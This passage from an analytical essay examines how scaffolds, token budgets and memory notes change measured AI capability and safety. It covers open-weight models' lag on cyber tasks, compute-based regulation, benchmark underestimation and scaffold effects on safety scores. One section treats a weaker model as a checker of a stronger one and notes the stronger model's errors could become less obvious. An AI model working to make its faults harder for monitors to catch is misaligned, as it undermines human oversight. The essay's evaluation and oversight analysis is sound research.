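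The scores come from models run with a mix of scaffolds. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with consistent settings in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and takes other results from official leaderboards and developers' reports. The four-month lag therefore measures neither bare models nor models that all have good scaffolds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released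 five months earlier.

AISI also tested models on a "cyber range", a simulated company network in which an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model even when it came out, so the headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is.

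AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million per run on the range. Its July report doesn't name the scaffold, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the one for the short tasks as "a simple agent scaffold". AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Raising the token limit alone, even to 50 million, didn't change which closed models the open-weight models matched on the short tasks.

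AISI found that the lag had shrunk, while Epoch AI found that it had grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The two organisations tested different abilities, and the lag varies a lot between tests. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open-weight models that catch up with one generation of closed models may still trail the next. Aspen Digital, a US policy group, reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested a later open-weight model,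 Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

None of these measurements shows what would happen if people gave open-weight models good notes. But if 8 ECI points correspond to four to six months, a scaffold worth 2 points more to open-weight models than to closed ones would shorten the lag by roughly one to one and a half months, which is a meaningful part of the time defenders have.

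### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Such a rule is practical because regulators can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model, and because for years more compute reliably meant more capability.

The connection between training compute and capability has already weakened, even without scaffolds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its original version scores 126 on the ECI. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. GPT-4 is therefore above the EU threshold, while the much more capable Kimi K2.5 is below it.

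Scaffolds that narrow gaps would weaken the connection further, because models below the threshold would perform more like those above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this argument about inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. Someone could spend enough on running a model below the threshold to match one above it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, but developers are raising them quickly.

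If scaffolds widen gaps, compute would be a better guide to which models are strongest. A fixed compute threshold could still miss dangerous models, because memory might make a model below the threshold dangerously capable even if it helps stronger models more.

One possible fix is a second, lower threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests covering models above 10²⁶ operations, and those above perhaps 10²⁴ if their developers have trained them to benefit from heavy inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes approximating capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute.

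Neither repair works well for memory, because memory can raise a score with little extra computation. In IBM's trial, selected guidelines raised gpt-oss-120b's score by more than 15 points while its token use rose by only about 5%. Writing the guidelines also took computation, but only once. A regulator that counted computation for both training and inference would have seen almost no change in the total.

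*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing rules, finds that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference compute. It still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen for models that need testing, which seems right. The threshold can identify models that are probably capable, but regulators need other evidence before they treat a model below it as safe.

### Competence in a text file

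A weak model can gain some of a strong model's competence from supplied memory, without access to the strong model's weights. Weak models improved this way in the web-navigation and kitchen studies.

A developer can secure a model's weights and cut off access to it, but it can't recall a file of procedures that a user has already saved and shared, just as it can't recall weights it has published. The file is also small and works with many models, so a person could keep it and use it with each new open-weight release.

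Still, a text file transfers much less than weights do. A model has to be able to follow the file, and the weakest model on SkillsBench gained far less than most others from the same skills. Notes also tend to become less useful when the task changes. Unlike weights, notes are readable, so a company that hosts a library of skills can check it for procedures that would help with something dangerous, though it can't check files that people exchange privately.

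The greatest concern is therefore a model that is almost capable enough but lacks a specific procedure. Testing it without that procedure would give a result that was accurate at the time but could be out of date as soon as someone wrote the procedure down.

### Tests that understate the strongest systems

If scaffolds widen gaps, a test in one plain scaffold may be roughly accurate for a weak model but greatly underestimate a strong one. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how large the error can be.

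In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the kind of testing AISI does. In their main experiment, they ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct scaffold, which summarised older parts of the conversation when the context grew too long and let the model submit any number of answers. The budgets went up to 5–30 million tokens per attempt, far more than is usual for most of the benchmarks.

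The larger budgets added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the newer models' abilities more than the older models'.

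But this depends on how the budget is divided. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones of the same total length, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split, and some of the newest did worse with it. So the gap between old and new models tends to be wider with one long attempt than with many short ones. These results are tentative, because the comparison covered only six models and included only 12 tasks from FrontierMath.

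AISI knowingly accepts some understatement of models' capabilities. It keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens on its short cyber tasks to compare models over time, and says that without the limit, success rates would be too high to estimate time horizons. It also reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits on its cyber ranges. A low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend but a poor way to find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous level.

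A correct ranking isn't enough for that purpose either, because a regulator with a danger threshold needs the absolute score. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), a study of 33 scaffolds in which agents' rank order stayed stable when the scaffold changed, but predictions of their absolute scores got worse.

### Scaffolds and measured safety

A scaffold can also change how safely a model behaves, which is a different matter from how much it can do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered his main hypotheses in advance and tested six models on 2,617 questions from four sets:

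- BBQ, which tests for social bias, for example by asking which of two people committed a crime when the text doesn't reveal it
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones
- a set of opinion questions that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe

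Each model answered every question in four ways, using a direct call, a ReAct loop, a multi-agent scaffold and a map-reduce scaffold. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results. This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them, after excluding empty answers, answers for which the provider had served the wrong model, and those with a few other faults.

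On average across models and question sets, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Here too, a small average effect hides a large change in the gap between two models. The scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in the whole study, but on the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Claude's score therefore fell by 35.6 points relative to Llama 4's, nearly as much as the 38-point range across all six models without a scaffold (11% to 49%).

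Part of the map-reduce effect may come from the test's format. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, and when the model split them up, the parts usually lost the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing a question from multiple-choice to open-ended could change measured safety by 5 to 20 points. A lower score with map-reduce therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would behave worse in real use.

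The small effect of ReAct also needs a caveat, because the scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the responses. In the rest, "ReAct" was a single call with a different prompt. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and the agents had no access to outside information or lessons from earlier tasks.

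The study therefore can't show whether lasting memory makes models more or less safe, and it didn't test dangerous capabilities. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, which is another reason for independent replication. The study does give good evidence that a model's safety score from direct calls may not hold in a scaffold, and that the score can rise for one model and fall for another.

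### A weaker model as a checker

Companies may want to use a cheaper or more trusted model to check a stronger model's work. A wide capability gap makes this difficult, because the checker may not understand what it is checking. Memory could help by giving the checker a list of faults that reviewers have found before, or a record of what the stronger model did last week so that it can notice changes in the model's behavior.

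The stronger model can use memory too. Suppose it makes 100 serious mistakes a month and the checker, without notes, catches 60, so 40 get through. With notes, the checker catches 75 and 25 get through. If the stronger model also gets notes, it might make only 50 mistakes, but the rest would probably be less obvious. If the checker caught 20 of them, 30 would get through, which is fewer than when neither model has notes but more than when only the checker does.

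Developers can choose which models get the notes, so they can deliberately use memory to narrow this gap. They should also keep the checker's memory separate from that of the model it checks. If the checker relies on the other model's notes, a false claim in them could mislead both.

There is little direct evidence on any of this, because the memory experiments scored agents on their own tasks, not on checking another model's work. Gringras's multi-agent scaffold included a critic told to look for unsafe, biased or sycophantic answers, but on average the scaffold brought no improvement. The critic was the same model that wrote the answers and had no memory, so the result is more relevant to self-criticism than to oversight of a stronger model.

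### Would memory help with hazardous tasks?

Much of this may not apply to the tasks that matter most for safety. The evidence on memory comes from office chores, web shopping, games and software repairs. IBM's team found that memory mostly helps a model complete tasks it had nearly solved without it, so a model that is far from able to carry out a hazardous task might gain nothing from memory.

The cyber tests give some support for this. On AISI's 32-step range, Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the end, even when allowed 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. The extra tokens that a scaffold uses for reflection and retries would probably not have got it much further.

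GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from its records whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Better memory might fix a failure to keep track of the plan, but a missing skill would be harder to fix unless someone who has the skill can write it down in a form the model can use.

The objection is convincing for models far below a dangerous level, and it gives good reason not to assume that adding memory will turn a small model into a serious threat. It is much less reassuring about models just below that level, whose failures are by definition near-misses. An open-weight model a few months behind the leaders could easily be that close.

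### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator who tests an agent with an empty memory measures how it performs when it is first used. To estimate how it could perform after more use, the evaluator can let it practise on one set of tasks, freeze its memory and test it on another set, as in the better experiments on self-written notes. A second version of the test should supply the best notes that a stronger model or an expert can write, because a determined user would look for those. If the agent keeps learning after release, the evaluator will need to repeat the test, including the part that measures safe behaviour.

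A plain scaffold shared by all models is best for comparing them. To judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, an evaluator also needs to test it in the best scaffold available for that model, and should give more weight to the higher score. If a model does far better in one scaffold than in another, there may be further improvements that nobody has found yet.

Token budgets should be equal and cover a wide range. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on its cyber tasks by about the same number of points, so a result at a single budget is an arbitrary point on a rising line. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, which is close to the performance effect, and results at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could do, which is close to the access effect.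 The total should also include the tokens used to write the memory, at least for the first user, although anyone who copies the notes can use them without spending those tokens.

Testing all of this requires more runs, but the cost is manageable for an important model. A 100-million-token run on AISI's cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, 40 runs (ten in each of two scaffolds, with and without memory) would cost about $3,400, plus the cost of filling the memory.
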